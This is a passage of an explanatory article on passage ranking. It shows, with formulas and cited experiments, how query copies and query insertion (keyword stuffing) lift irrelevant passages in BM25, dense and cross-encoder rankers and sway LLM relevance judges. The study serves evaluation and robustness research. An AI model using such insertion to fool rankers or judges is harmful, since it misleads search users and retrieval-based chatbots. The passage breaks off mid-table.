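# Term Overlap as a Shortcut in Passage Ranking: Query Copies, Inserted Queries and Document Expansion

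## How do passage rankers score a text, and when is word overlap a shortcut?

Passage ranking is the task of sorting short texts by how well each one answers a query. Search engines do it for every search. It also matters for chatbots that look something up before replying, because their language model receives only the few top-ranked passages (Gruber, 2026, *Decision Models as Rerankers*).

A *passage ranker* scores each passage for a query and sorts the passages by score. For decades the score came from *term overlap*, the degree to which a passage contains the words of the query. Neural networks now do much of the scoring, and they can recognize an answer that is worded differently from the query. Term overlap still affects many of their scores, sometimes when it has no bearing on whether the passage answers the query. Researchers study this by replacing a passage with the query itself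 (a *query copy*), by adding the query to an otherwise unchanged passage (*query injection*), and by appending queries that a model predicts the passage would answer (*document expansion*).

### Two stages, three passages

Take the query *why do leaves change color in fall* and three invented passages:

- **The chlorophyll passage:** "As autumn days shorten, trees stop making chlorophyll. The green pigment breaks down, and the yellows and oranges beneath it show through."
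- **The photo passage:** "Why do leaves change color in fall? Readers send us this question every year. Post your own pictures of fall leaves below."
- **The museum passage:** "The museum opens at nine on weekdays. Visitors can buy tickets at the north gate."

The chlorophyll passage answers the query without using any of its content words. The photo passage contains all of them but doesn't answer the query. The museum passage is unrelated.

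Large search systems almost always rank such passages in two steps, according to *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025). A fast first stage scans the whole collection, which may hold billions of texts, and returns a short list of candidates. A slower, more accurate model, the reranker, then scores and reorders only those candidates. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) gives 50 to 1,000 as the usual number of candidates and stresses that no reranker can recover a passage the first stage missed. If the first stage matches words, the chlorophyll passage never reaches the reranker.

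### BM25

The standard word-matching formula is BM25, which dates from the 1990s and is still a common first stage. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, write it as

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\log\frac{N-\text{df}(t)+0.5}{\text{df}(t)+0.5}\cdot\frac{\text{tf}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\text{tf}(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{l_d}{L}\right)}$$

The sum includes only the terms *t* that occur in both the query *q* and the passage *d*.

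The logarithm measures how rare a term is. *N* is the number of passages in the collection, and df(*t*) is the number that contain the term. With natural logarithms, a term found in one passage in a thousand has a weight of about 6.9, a term found in one in ten has a weight of about 2.2, and a term found in half of all passages has a weight of zero.

The fraction on the right accounts for repetition and length. In it, tf(*t*,*d*) is the number of times the term occurs in the passage, *l_d* is the passage's length and *L* is the average length in the collection. The constant *k*₁ controls how quickly the gain from each further occurrence shrinks. In a passage of average length with *k*₁ = 1.2, one occurrence counts 1, two count 1.38 and three count 1.57, and the total stays below 2.2 however often the term occurs. The constant *b* sets the penalty for length. With *b* = 0.75 and the same *k*₁,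 a single occurrence counts 1.26 in a passage half the average length and 0.71 in one twice the average. Xu and colleagues give typical ranges of 1.2 to 2.0 for *k*₁ and 0.5 to 0.8 for *b*.

Suppose each of the words *leaves*, *change*, *color* and *fall* occurs in one passage in a thousand, the system discards very common words such as *why* and *in*, and the photo passage has average length. *Leaves* and *fall* occur twice in the photo passage and the other two words once, so its score is 6.9 × (1.38 + 1.38 + 1 + 1), or about 33. BM25 gives zero to both the chlorophyll passage, which is the best of the three, and the museum passage, which is unrelated.

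A searcher and a writer can use different words for the same idea, which researchers call the vocabulary mismatch problem. In their survey, Lin and colleagues give the example of someone who searches for a "tragic love story" when Shakespeare wrote of "star-crossed lovers".

### The neural families

Most neural rankers start from a language model, such as Google's BERT (2018), that has been pretrained on large amounts of running text. Developers then fine-tune the model on queries paired with relevant passages. Nearly all the rankers in the experiments below are *pointwise*, as *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term. A pointwise ranker takes one query and one passage, ignores all other candidates, and returns one number, R(*q*,*d*) = *s*. The families of rankers differ in the stage at which the query and passage interact.

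A **learned sparse model** processes the query and the passage separately, and for each it assigns a weight to every word in its vocabulary. The score is high when the same words have high weights in both. EPIC, a BERT-based model tested in *ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020), works this way. Like BM25, it matches word by word, but its weights come from a network that has processed the whole text, so *leaves* can get some weight for the chlorophyll passage even though the word never occurs there.

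A **dense retriever** turns the query and the passage into one vector each (a list of at least a few hundred numbers) and scores the passage by how similar the two vectors are, usually using the cosine of the angle between them. Texts with related meanings should have similar vectors even when their wording differs. A system can compute all passage vectors in advance, which makes the method fast enough for a first stage. However, according to *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a single vector often captures fine-grained cues poorly, including word-level ones.

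A **late-interaction model** such as ColBERT keeps one vector per word piece, a word piece being a short word or a fragment of a longer one. For each piece of the query it finds the most similar piece of the passage, and it adds up these best similarities:

$$R(q,d)=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\; \mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$$

A query word's best match in the passage is often the same word, but the vectors also depend on context, so *autumn* can match *fall*. Passage vectors can again be computed in advance.

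A **cross-encoder** takes the query and passage as one text, joined by a separator, and outputs a single relevance score. *Injecting the BM25 Score as Text Improves BERT-Based Re-rankers* (Askari, Abolghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes the common BERT version, in which a final linear layer computes the score from the vector of a special marker at the start of the input. Versions built on T5, a model that generates text, use the likelihood that the next word is "true" rather than "false". Every word of the query can interact with every word of the passage. Nothing about a passage can be computed before the query arrives, so cross-encoders are used as rerankers.

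An **LLM relevance judge** is a large language model prompted to assess how relevant a passage is to a query. It takes an instruction, the query and the passage, and returns a grade or the probability of an answer. *MSRS* (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to score the relevance of each of the top 20 documents. Gruber asked so-called decision models whether passages were relevant, yes or no, and sorted the passages by the probability of "yes". This class of models appeared in September 2026 and returns probabilities without generating text. LLM judges are not sharply distinct from cross-encoders. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin and colleagues note that a well-calibrated pointwise reranker estimates the probability of relevance and can itself serve as a judge.

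Some language-model rankers process the whole candidate list at once, so a passage's result depends on the other passages and their order. When Gruber shuffled the candidates in a test set of scientific claims, the decision model Drex Max v1.1 lost two thirds of its ranking quality. Experiments that alter one passage and compare scores are much easier to interpret with pointwise rankers, which score each passage separately.

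### Datasets and metrics

Most of the neural rankers in this literature were trained on MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset. The paper that introduced it, *MS MARCO* (2016), reports 1,010,916 anonymized questions from Bing's search logs and 8,841,823 passages from 3.6 million web documents. Passages have an average of 56 words, counted by splitting the text at spaces. The ranking training set has about 503,000 queries, with an average of barely more than one passage marked relevant per query. The negative examples are passages that BM25 retrieved but nobody marked as relevant, and some of them probably do answer the query.

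Such sparse labels are a poor basis for testing, so TREC, a yearly evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST, produced denser ones in its 2019 Deep Learning track (DL 2019). *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes 43 queries over the MS MARCO passages, with 9,260 human judgments on a four-point scale, or about 215 per query.

| Grade | Meaning | In the running example |
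|---|---|---|
| 3, perfectly relevant | devoted to the query, contains the exact answer | chlorophyll passage |
| 2, highly relevant | has some answer, but unclear or buried in other material | none |
| 1, related | on the topic, does not answer | photo passage |
| 0, irrelevant | nothing to do with the query | museum passage |

Grade 1 is useful for studying term overlap because it marks passages that are on topic but don't answer the query. MacAvaney and colleagues report that 17% of the judged passages have grade 1, while 56% have grade 0, 19% have grade 2 and 7% have grade 3.

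Three metrics turn a ranking into a number. Suppose a ranker puts the photo passage first, the chlorophyll passage second and the museum passage third.

*Precision at 1* is the share of queries whose top result is relevant. For DL 2019 passages, yes/no metrics like this one count only grades 2 and 3 as relevant, so the example scores 0.

*Reciprocal rank* is one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, here 1/2. Its average over queries is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

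*nDCG@10*, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, uses all four grades and the first ten positions:

$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{\text{IDCG@10}}\sum_{r=1}^{10}\frac{2^{g_r}-1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Here *g_r* is the grade of the passage at position *r*, and IDCG@10 is the same sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The example scores (1 + 7/1.58) / (7 + 1/1.58), or 0.71. (Some implementations use the grade itself in place of 2^g − 1, which gives 0.80.) A ranking can therefore score fairly high with a useless passage on top, so it helps to check precision at 1 as well when one kind of passage may be ranking unfairly high.

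BM25 with default settings scored 0.506 nDCG@10 on DL 2019, and the best run that year, a BERT system, scored 0.765. Neural rankers beat traditional ones by more on passages than on full documents. Craswell and colleagues suggest this is because short texts are more likely to miss the query's exact words, but they also note that some teams had practiced on a public leaderboard for the passage task. The choice of first-stage retriever also makes a large difference. In *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026), the dense retriever E5 scored 0.20 higher than BM25 on the same queries.

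MacAvaney and colleagues report mean reciprocal rank for the models they probed, each of which reranked the candidates supplied with DL 2019.

| Ranker | Family | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word matching | 0.627 |
| EPIC | learned sparse | 0.809 |
| SBERT | dense, trained on sentence similarity and not on relevance | 0.465 |
| ANCE | dense | 0.852 |
| ColBERT | late interaction | 0.873 |
| BERT | cross-encoder | 0.809 |
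| T5-base | cross-encoder | 0.868 |
| T5-large | cross-encoder | 0.857 |

With 43 queries, one query can shift these averages by up to 0.023, so the order among the top few means little.

### The pairwise preference score

These metrics need a human grade for every passage, and standard evaluation programs count a passage without a grade as irrelevant. That is a problem for anyone who wants to alter a passage and see what happens, since nobody has judged the altered text. MacAvaney and colleagues compare two texts directly instead. Each of their samples consists of a query and two texts, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that differ mainly in one property, and it receives a value of +1, 0 or −1:

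$$\text{eff}(q,d_1,d_2)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } R(q,d_1)-R(q,d_2)>\delta\\ -1 & \text{if } R(q,d_1)-R(q,d_2)<-\delta\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The *pairwise preference score* is the average of these values over all samples. It ranges from −1, when *d*₂ scores clearly higher in every sample, to +1, when *d*₁ does.

The threshold δ keeps trivial score differences from counting. Rankers score on different scales, so each needs its own δ. To set it, the researchers ranked the DL 2019 candidates with each ranker, measured the nine gaps between neighboring scores in the top ten for each query, and used the median of all these gaps as that ranker's δ. A difference larger than δ is larger than half of the gaps near the top of a real ranking, so it would plausibly change the order. When the researchers varied the threshold, results were sometimes unstable at very small values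 but had generally stabilized by the median.

A score of +0.34 may mean that *d*₁ wins 67% of the pairs and loses 33%, or that it wins 34% and the rest are too close to call. Similarly, a score near zero may mean that wins and losses balance, or that nearly all pairs are too close to call. How far a win exceeds δ does not affect the score.

Probe scores also vary with the random seed used in training. MacAvaney and colleagues trained the BERT cross-encoder and EPIC five times each with different seeds. On probes that alter a passage's text, the scores had an average standard deviation of about 0.11 for BERT and 0.17 for EPIC, so a difference of 0.1 between two models on such a probe is weak evidence about their architectures.

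### When overlap stops being evidence

Shared words are useful evidence of relevance, and a ranker that ignored them would do worse. Askari and colleagues call the presence of query words in a document one of the strongest signals of relevance, and BM25 scores 0.506 on DL 2019 using only word statistics and length. People who explain something usually name it, so a passage that contains *leaves*, *color* and *fall* is far more likely to explain autumn foliage than a random passage. Someone searching for a surname or a part number may want only passages that contain that exact string.

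Relevance is a relation between a text and what a person wants to know. Assessors have to judge it, and they often disagree. Lin and colleagues cite about 60% as a common figure for the overlap between two assessors' judgments. Word overlap between a query and a text is a clue to relevance, but it can mislead.

Machine-learning researchers call a clue a shortcut when models rely on it even where it doesn't work. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) sorts test items into *shortcut examples*, which a simple rule solves, and *anti-shortcut examples*, on which the rule fails. A model that has learned only the rule can do very well on the first kind and badly on the second. One such rule is to choose the answer option that shares the most words with the text and the question. In multiple-choice tests, models learned this rule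 early in training, but a rule based on telltale words later overtook it. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the models' attention mechanism makes them good at spotting repeated words from the start. They studied question answering, so the finding may not hold for rankers.

A ranker uses a *lexical shortcut* when it relies on term overlap even though overlap and relevance favor different passages. In the running example, only the comparison between the chlorophyll and photo passages tests for this, because the chlorophyll passage is more relevant but the photo passage shares more words with the query. A ranker that places the photo passage first makes the error that a lexical shortcut would produce. Ranking the photo passage above the museum passage doesn't show whether the ranker used the shortcut, because the photo passage has more query words and is also more relevant. Comparing the chlorophyll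 and museum passages is uninformative too, because neither shares any words with the query.

Even so, the error alone does not establish the cause. The photo passage also opens with a question, and it has the word *leaves* where the chlorophyll passage has only *trees*. Any of these differences might raise its score, and one pair of passages is not enough to tell which did. If BM25 made this error, overlap would be the clear cause because its formula contains little else, but identifying the cause in a neural ranker takes controlled comparisons.

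The training data give some reason to expect mixed behavior. MS MARCO's negative examples come from BM25's results, so they share words with the query, and a network cannot learn to reject them by counting matches. This should discourage the shortcut. But because the negatives are ordinary web passages, presumably few of them consist of the bare query or have the query pasted into unrelated prose, so training does little to determine what score such texts get.

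## Why does a copy of the query outscore real passages?

Replacing the text of the chlorophyll passage with *why do leaves change color in fall* produces a query copy. It contains every word of the query but has no information for the searcher, so it could earn grade 1 at best on the scale that Craswell and colleagues describe. Yet several kinds of ranker will place it above every real passage in the collection.

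For some rankers, a short proof from the scoring formula shows that a copy of the query will outscore real passages, whatever the training data. For others, the formula doesn't determine the result, and only an experiment can show whether the copy wins. This difference affects how much we can learn about lexical shortcuts from a copy's high score.

### BM25

BM25 adds one contribution per query word: the word's rarity weight times a factor for repetition and length. Suppose the query has five different words, the average passage has 73, and *k*₁ and *b* are 1.2 and 0.75. The copy contains each query word once and is five words long. Its factor for each word is therefore

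$$\frac{1\times 2.2}{1+1.2\left(0.25+0.75\times\frac{5}{73}\right)}=\frac{2.2}{1.362}\approx 1.62$$

In an average-length passage, a word that occurs three times gets a factor of only 1.57, and one that occurs four times gets 1.69. If all the query words occur equally often, the passage needs each of them four times to outscore the copy. Those repetitions would take up 20 of its 73 words, and few people write that way.

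(The figure of 73 comes from Askari and colleagues, who count more words per MS MARCO passage than the 56 that splitting at spaces gives. With 56 the answer is still four. They also write BM25 without the factor *k*₁ + 1, which turns 1.62 into 0.73 and changes no ranking.)

More generally, a passage of length *l_d* that contains each query word *t* times beats the copy of a query of length *l_q* if

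$$t>\frac{1-b+b\,l_d/L}{1-b+b\,l_q/L}$$

The constant *k*₁ cancels, so the copy's lead comes entirely from the length penalty. To outscore the copy, a passage of half the average length must contain each query word three times, and one of twice the average length must contain each six times. Lowering *b* weakens this penalty and shrinks the lead. The search toolkit Anserini sets *b* to 0.4 by default, and *BEIR* (2021), a benchmark of 18 retrieval datasets, uses that setting for its BM25 results. At this setting, an average-length passage needs each word only twice.

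A missing word lowers a passage's score far more than a low count does. If the five query words are equally rare, the copy scores 5 × 1.62, or about 8.1 units. An average-length passage that lacks one of the words would need 14 occurrences of each of the other four to match that. A passage that lacks two cannot match it, because each word's factor stays below 2.2 and the remaining three add up to less than 6.6. In the running example, the copy is four words long after the system discards *why*, *do* and *in*, and it scores about 45. The photo passage scored 33 and the chlorophyll passage scored zero.

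Repeating the query raises the score further. Writing it *m* times in a row multiplies both the word counts and the length by *m*, and the factor for each word becomes

$$\frac{2.2}{1.06+0.30/m}$$

One copy of the query gives a BM25 value of 1.62, two give 1.82, four give 1.94, and the value keeps rising toward a limit of 2.07. Repeating any text that contains a query word raises its BM25 score in the same way. Retrieval researchers consider this desirable, and LNC2, one of their axioms for scoring formulas, holds that joining a text to copies of itself shouldn't lower its score. Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024) tested this on 250 pairs of queries and retrieved texts in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*, and BM25 obeyed the axiom 99.6% of the time.

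### Dense retrievers

Now let a single network *f* turn both the query and the passage into vectors, and let the score be the cosine of the angle between them:

$$R(q,d)=\frac{f(q)\cdot f(d)}{\lVert f(q)\rVert\,\lVert f(d)\rVert}\le 1$$

If *d* is a copy of the query, the network receives the same input twice and returns the same vector both times. The angle between the vectors is zero, so their cosine is 1, the maximum. A real passage could tie with the copy only if its vector pointed in exactly the same direction. Repeating the query within *d* can't raise the score and may lower it, because the doubled query is a new input whose vector may point in a slightly different direction.

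This argument doesn't depend on word overlap. It holds for a network with random weights, and for an ideal network whose vectors capture meaning perfectly and ignore wording. A copy of the query at the top of a cosine ranking is therefore not evidence of a lexical shortcut, because the system ranks texts by their similarity to the question, and no text is more similar to the question than the question itself.

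Many dense retrievers don't meet the conditions of the proof, though. Some use separate networks for queries and passages, as DPR, an early dense retriever, does with two BERT models. Training pulls the query model's vector for a question toward the passage model's vector for a text that answers it, but it doesn't require the two models to give the question the same vector.

Other models use the same network for queries and passages but mark the two differently. E5, for example, puts the word "query" in front of each query and "passage" in front of each passage, so the network receives slightly different texts for a query and its copy. Their vectors should still be close, but training also brings the vectors of questions and their answers together, so an answer might end up closer to the query than the copy does.

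The dot product also loosens the guarantee, because it multiplies the cosine by the lengths of both vectors. The copy's score is the squared length of the query vector, and a passage with a longer vector can exceed that. If the query vector has length 5, the copy scores 25, but a passage whose vector has length 6 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query scores 5 × 6 × 0.9, or 27. *Maximum Inner-Product Search using Tree Data-structures* (2012) notes that a point's cosine with itself is 1, but many other points may have a larger inner product with it than it has with itself. Scaling all passage vectors to the same length removes the problem. As *Asymmetric LSH (ALSH) for Sublinear Time Maximum Inner Product Search (MIPS)* (2014) points out, finding the largest inner product is then the same as finding the nearest neighbor, and with a shared encoder the copy is at distance zero.

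It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *BEIR* compared two dense retrievers trained on MS MARCO that differed only in using the cosine or the dot product. On every dataset, the cosine model preferred shorter texts. The difference was largest on a collection of 171,000 COVID-19 papers, about 42,000 of which have a title but no abstract. The cosine model favored these bare titles, while the dot-product model mostly returned papers with abstracts and scored 15.3 points higher (though it did worse on most other datasets). *BEIR* explains that longer texts get longer vectors, and vector length affects the dot product but not the cosine. A query copy is very short, so the dot product should put it at a disadvantage. But Thakur and colleagues ran three other dense retrievers with dot products, and all three still returned very short texts. A copy is therefore not guaranteed the top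 score under the dot product, but it may still get it.

Where the guarantee no longer holds, a passage might outscore the copy by containing something the copy lacks, such as the answer. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) compared passages that differed only in the answer they contained. Across eight dense retrievers, including DPR, E5 and Qwen3-Embedding, passages scored higher when they contained an answer that was likely according to the model. This held even when the passage stated the wrong relation between that answer and the subject of the query. A bare question contains no answer, so it doesn't get this boost. The paper didn't test copies, and it is unknown whether the boost is large enough to outweigh the advantage of a vector nearly identical to the query's.

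### Late interaction and learned sparse models

The same argument applies to a late-interaction model, once per word piece. If the model encodes the copy exactly as it encodes the query, the best match for each query vector is an identical vector in the copy. When vectors have length 1, each of these matches scores 1, so the total equals the number of query vectors, which is the highest score any text can get. For the leaves query, that total is 7, assuming one piece per word. A passage that uses *leaves* in another sense usually scores less than 1 for that word, because the surrounding words change its vector.

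ColBERT meets these conditions only approximately. It scales its vectors to length 1, but it marks the start of queries and passages with different symbols and pads short queries, but not passages, with mask symbols. The copy's vectors therefore differ a little from the query's, and the padding adds query vectors that have no exact counterpart in the copy. A copy will very probably still score high, but it isn't guaranteed to rank first.

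Learned sparse models usually score a passage by taking a dot product, which multiplies the query's weight for each vocabulary word by the passage's weight and adds up the products. A long passage can therefore outscore a copy of the query if the model gives it larger weights for the words that have weight in the query. Some of these models also weight queries and passages by different rules, so a copy doesn't have the same weights as the query.

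### Cross-encoders

A cross-encoder reads the query and passage together, so it has no separate vectors to compare. When the passage is a copy of the query, the input is the same sentence twice. The scoring formula has no built-in comparison of the two halves, so identical halves don't automatically get the maximum score. Depending on its weights, the network could give this input the highest score or the lowest.

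A cross-encoder could plausibly learn to score a copy of the query either high or low. In the training data, passages that answer a query tend to share its words, and a copy shares all of them. But the passages marked relevant are mostly statements, so the model could easily learn that a question alone doesn't answer the query. Two cross-encoders of the same design might disagree, since MacAvaney and colleagues' probe scores changed considerably when only the random seed was different.

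Whether an LLM relevance judge rejects a bare copy of the query also has to be tested, even if its instructions say that a relevant passage must contain the answer. The closest evidence is about insertion. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* that placing query words in random passages strongly influenced the labels.

### Four ways to run the replacement

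Experimenters can measure a ranker's preference for query copies by replacing passages with copies, reranking and checking the metrics. The result depends heavily on which passages they replace, because each copy inherits the relevance label of the original passage. A seven-word query that answers nothing may therefore be labeled "perfectly relevant".

A hypothetical pointwise ranker scores every copy of the query above every real passage. An average DL 2019 query has about 215 judged passages, of which about 56 count as relevant (grade 2 or 3). If the ranker sorts only these 215, with ties in random order, it should get roughly the following scores.

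| Passages replaced by the copy | Precision at 1 | MRR | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the relevant ones | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| only the non-relevant ones | 0 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| all of them | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

The ranker and its preference are the same in every row.

**Replacing only the relevant passages** makes the ranker look perfect. All 56 copies go to the top and all carry a "relevant" label. A careless reader might conclude that the ranker finds relevant passages even with their content gone. (The nDCG@10 is lower because the copies of grade 2 and grade 3 passages are now identical, and the ranker has no way of putting the grade 3 ones first. With yes/no labels it would be 1 as well.)

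When only the non-relevant passages are replaced with copies of the query, the same preference for copies hurts the ranking badly, and about 159 copies rank above the first real answer. This result is just as easy to misread in the other direction, because a ranker that scores copies low would get a perfect yes/no score here even if it couldn't recognize answers.

Replacing every candidate with a copy of the query measures nothing about the ranker, because all the texts are identical and receive equal scores. The order then depends on how the software breaks ties, and many programs keep tied items in the order they arrived in. *WhatWorkedBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents understand experiments, sorts documents by identifier before a stable sort by score, so tied documents stay in identifier order. If the candidates arrive in BM25's order instead, the evaluation reports BM25's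 respectable result as the ranker's, even though the ranker had no effect on the order.

**Comparing each copy with its own original** does not use the labels, and it is the only one of the four designs that measures the preference directly. If *d*₁ is the copy and *d*₂ is the passage it replaced, the imagined ranker gets a pairwise preference score of +1, or a little less if some of the differences fall below the threshold δ. The grade of the original still affects how to interpret the score. Preferring the copy is clearly an error when the original is the chlorophyll passage, but arguably right when it is the museum passage, since the copy is at least on topic. Nearly three quarters of the DL 2019 judgments are grade 0 or 1, so an average over all pairs would mostly reflect comparisons in which the original did not answer the query. It makes sense to report the pairs with grade 2 and 3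 originals separately.

### Near-copies in a debate archive

Published results on query copies are hard to find for any of these designs. MacAvaney and colleagues shuffled the words or sentences of passages, reduced words to their dictionary forms, introduced typos, and added generated queries or a non-relevant sentence, but none of their probes replaces the whole text with the query. The claims above about copies under BM25, shared encoders with cosine similarity, and late interaction are therefore derived from the formulas, as are the numbers in the table. For cross-encoders and LLM judges, there is no derivation and apparently no measurement.

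The closest thing to a measurement comes from Touché 2020, a collection that contains near-copies of queries by accident. It has 382,545 arguments from debate websites and 49 queries about controversial issues. Each argument has a title that states a claim and a body that is supposed to support it. Some debaters skipped a turn, leaving a title that closely resembles a query above an empty or useless body. For the query "Should social security be privatized?", the dense retriever DRAGON+ gave the top rank to an entry titled "Social Security R.I.B Should be Privatized", whose body was the single word "Pass".

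Thakur and colleagues counted similar errors, which they defined as top results with fewer than 20 words and no judgment of relevance. The last column gives each ranker's agreement with the axiom that repeating a text shouldn't lower its score.

| Ranker | Family | Short non-relevant text in first place | Agreement with the repetition axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word matching | 0.0% | 99.6% |
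| CITADEL+ | late interaction | 6.1% | 75.3% |
| SPLADEv2 | learned sparse | 22.4% | 60.6% |
| DRAGON+ | dense | 40.8% | 39.2% |
| Contriever | dense | 55.1% | 41.8% |
| TAS-B | dense | 59.2% | 35.2% |

TAS-B made the error on 29 of the 49 queries. Many of the retrieved texts had no relevance judgment and were counted as non-relevant, so the percentages may be somewhat too high. The overestimate is probably small, because 382 of the 429 short texts that did have a judgment were non-relevant.

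BM25's zero seems to conflict with the arithmetic above, in which the copy beats nearly everything, but the experimental setup probably explains it. BM25 scored title and body as separate fields with equal weight. A title that echoes the query gets the same score whatever the body contains, but a body that just says "Pass" adds nothing, while the body of a real argument about social security adds more. The length penalty was also weak, with *b* at 0.4. The derivation applies to a copy that is the whole text in a single field, and Touché offers almost no opportunity to test that.

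Thakur and colleagues suspect that neural rankers score the useless entries highly because of word overlap. These entries share most of their words with the query and are about as long as it is, which may put them close to it in vector space. Every ranker improved when the researchers removed all titles, and BM25 improved more than most. Both results are consistent with titles that echo the query raising the rank of bad entries. But brevity alone may also raise an entry's score. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) compared a single sentence containing the evidence for a query with the same sentence followed by the rest of its document, which repeated neither the evidence nor the name of the main entity. Dense retrievers scored the lone sentence higher. A query copy is both short and full of matches, and we can't tell from the Touché results how much each contributes.

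Thakur and colleagues tested no cross-encoders, so the archive leaves open exactly the case for which a measurement would be most useful.

### Does masking show that cross-encoders ignore matching words?

An older experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?*, Rau and Kamps (2022) used a BERT cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO to rerank BM25's top 1,000 passages for the 2020 Deep Learning track queries. In one run, they replaced every passage word that wasn't in the query with BERT's mask symbol, which stands for a hidden word. In another, they masked only the query words. They didn't retrain the model for either kind of input.

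| Ranker and input | nDCG@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, full passages | 0.496 | 0.671 |
| Cross-encoder, full passages | 0.693 | 0.809 |
| Cross-encoder, only query words visible | 0.317 | 0.444 |
| Cross-encoder, query words masked | 0.499 | 0.651 |

With only the query words visible, the cross-encoder did much worse than BM25. The comparison is fairly even because BM25 uses only the counts of query words and the passage's length, and masking the other words preserves both as long as the masks count as words. Rau and Kamps concluded that the cross-encoder doesn't make enough use of exact matches.

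There are two reasons this result doesn't show that a cross-encoder would give a query copy a low score. The first is that the masked passages are mostly masks, whereas a query copy is a normal English sentence. The chlorophyll passage would keep none of the query's content words, and the photo passage would keep its opening question, followed by a row of masks with *leaves* and *fall* somewhere among them. The model had never ranked anything like these texts, so it may well have done badly because the input was strange.

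The other reason is that the experiment measures whether the model can put damaged passages in the right order relative to one another, while a preference for copies is about whether one particular text scores higher than undamaged passages. A model could give every copy a near-maximal score and still be very bad at ranking masked passages. All 1,000 candidates already contained at least one query word, so the model had to use the number and position of the matches to judge which passages had once contained an answer, and a preference for copies wouldn't help it do that.

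With the query words masked, the cross-encoder lost about 0.19 nDCG@10 but still matched BM25 run on full passages, so it can evidently get a lot from the surrounding text. This doesn't show that it can do without the query words, though. BERT's pretraining consists largely of guessing masked words from their context, and Rau and Kamps note that the model may have been filling the query words back in.

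Askari and colleagues later repeated the test with only query words visible, on about 4,100 MS MARCO queries sorted by question type. They also concluded that the plain cross-encoder was worse at exact matching than BM25, but the gap was small for most question types. On questions asking for a number, the cross-encoder had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.177 against BM25's 0.200. On those asking for a description, it was slightly ahead, 0.224 to 0.215. The large deficit found in 2022 may be partly due to the particular model and the small set of queries.

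### When the copy is the right answer

So far, a copy that outranks real passages has counted as a failure because the searcher wanted an answer, but some searchers want text that matches their query. People who run question-and-answer sites want to know whether somebody has already asked a new question, so the system should find texts that say the same thing as the query. Similarly, someone who types in a line from a poem or the title of a paper usually wants the text that contains those words.

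*BEIR* includes two datasets for duplicate-question search. The larger one has 522,931 questions from Quora, and the task is to find those that mean the same as the query. Most of the rankers do very well, with BM25 scoring 0.789 nDCG@10, the dense retriever ANCE 0.852 and ColBERT 0.854. DPR, which has separate networks for queries and passages, scores 0.248. We would expect a low score if the two networks give the same question different vectors. But DPR also had different training data from the other rankers and came last on most of the other datasets, so the separate networks may not be the main cause.

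The cross-encoder was trained on MS MARCO, where the task is to find answers, yet it scored 0.825 on Quora after reranking BM25's top 100. It ranked rewordings of the query high, so it doesn't automatically give restated questions low scores. This is limited evidence about copies, because every candidate on Quora is a question and a restatement never has to compete with an answer.

In a third *BEIR* dataset, ArguAna, an exact copy of the query is always wrong. Each query is a whole argument from a debate website, 193 words long on average, and the task is to find the best counterargument. The text most similar to an argument is the argument itself, which is useless as a reply. For its ArguAna task, *WhatWorkedBench* removes every document whose text matches the query before the rest are ranked.

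## Does inserting the query lift a passage that has nothing to do with it?

With the leaves query inserted at the front, the museum passage reads: "Why do leaves change color in fall? The museum opens at nine on weekdays. Visitors can buy tickets at the north gate." It now contains every word of the query but still has no information about leaves. Web spammers have long added search terms to pages to try to rank higher, a practice known as *keyword stuffing*.

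The effect follows from BM25's formula. If the altered museum passage has average length, each of its four matching words adds 6.9, raising its score from zero to about 28. That is less than the photo passage's 33 but far more than the chlorophyll passage's zero. Each further insertion adds less. For a five-word query and a 56-word passage, the factor for each word is 0.97 after one insertion, 1.31 after two and 1.49 after three.

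BM25 is also a useful baseline for experiments on neural rankers because it ignores word order. Its score doesn't depend on where the query is inserted in the passage or on whether the surrounding text is fluent or random words, as long as the length and any chance matches with the query stay the same. If a neural ranker's score does change in these cases, the ranker is using something other than a count of shared words.

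### Random passages at the top of the ranking

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested this with the 97 queries of the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. For each query, they drew five random passages from MS MARCO and made five scrambled passages of the same length from randomly drawn words. They then inserted either the full query or its keywords (the query without very common words). In one set of runs, they placed the text at the start one, two or three times. In another, they placed it once, at the start, in the middle or at the end. Each percentage comes from 485 altered passages, five per query.

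The experiment covered five dense retrievers (BGE-base, BGE-large, Arctic-base and two versions of E5), four cross-encoders (MiniLM, RankT5-base and two sizes of MonoT5) and two LLM relevance judges (GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 8B). The retrievers ranked the altered passage against all 8.8 million passages in the collection, but the cross-encoders ranked it only against BM25's top 100. The judges graded it by itself on the 0 to 3 scale. The percentages can therefore be compared within each of these three groups but not between them.

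The table gives results for inserting the full query at the start of the passage. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of altered passages that ranked first, and the second is the percentage that ranked in the top five. For the two judges, the numbers are the percentages graded 3 and graded 2 or 3.

| Ranker | Random text, query once | Random text, three times | Scrambled text, query once | Scrambled text, three times |
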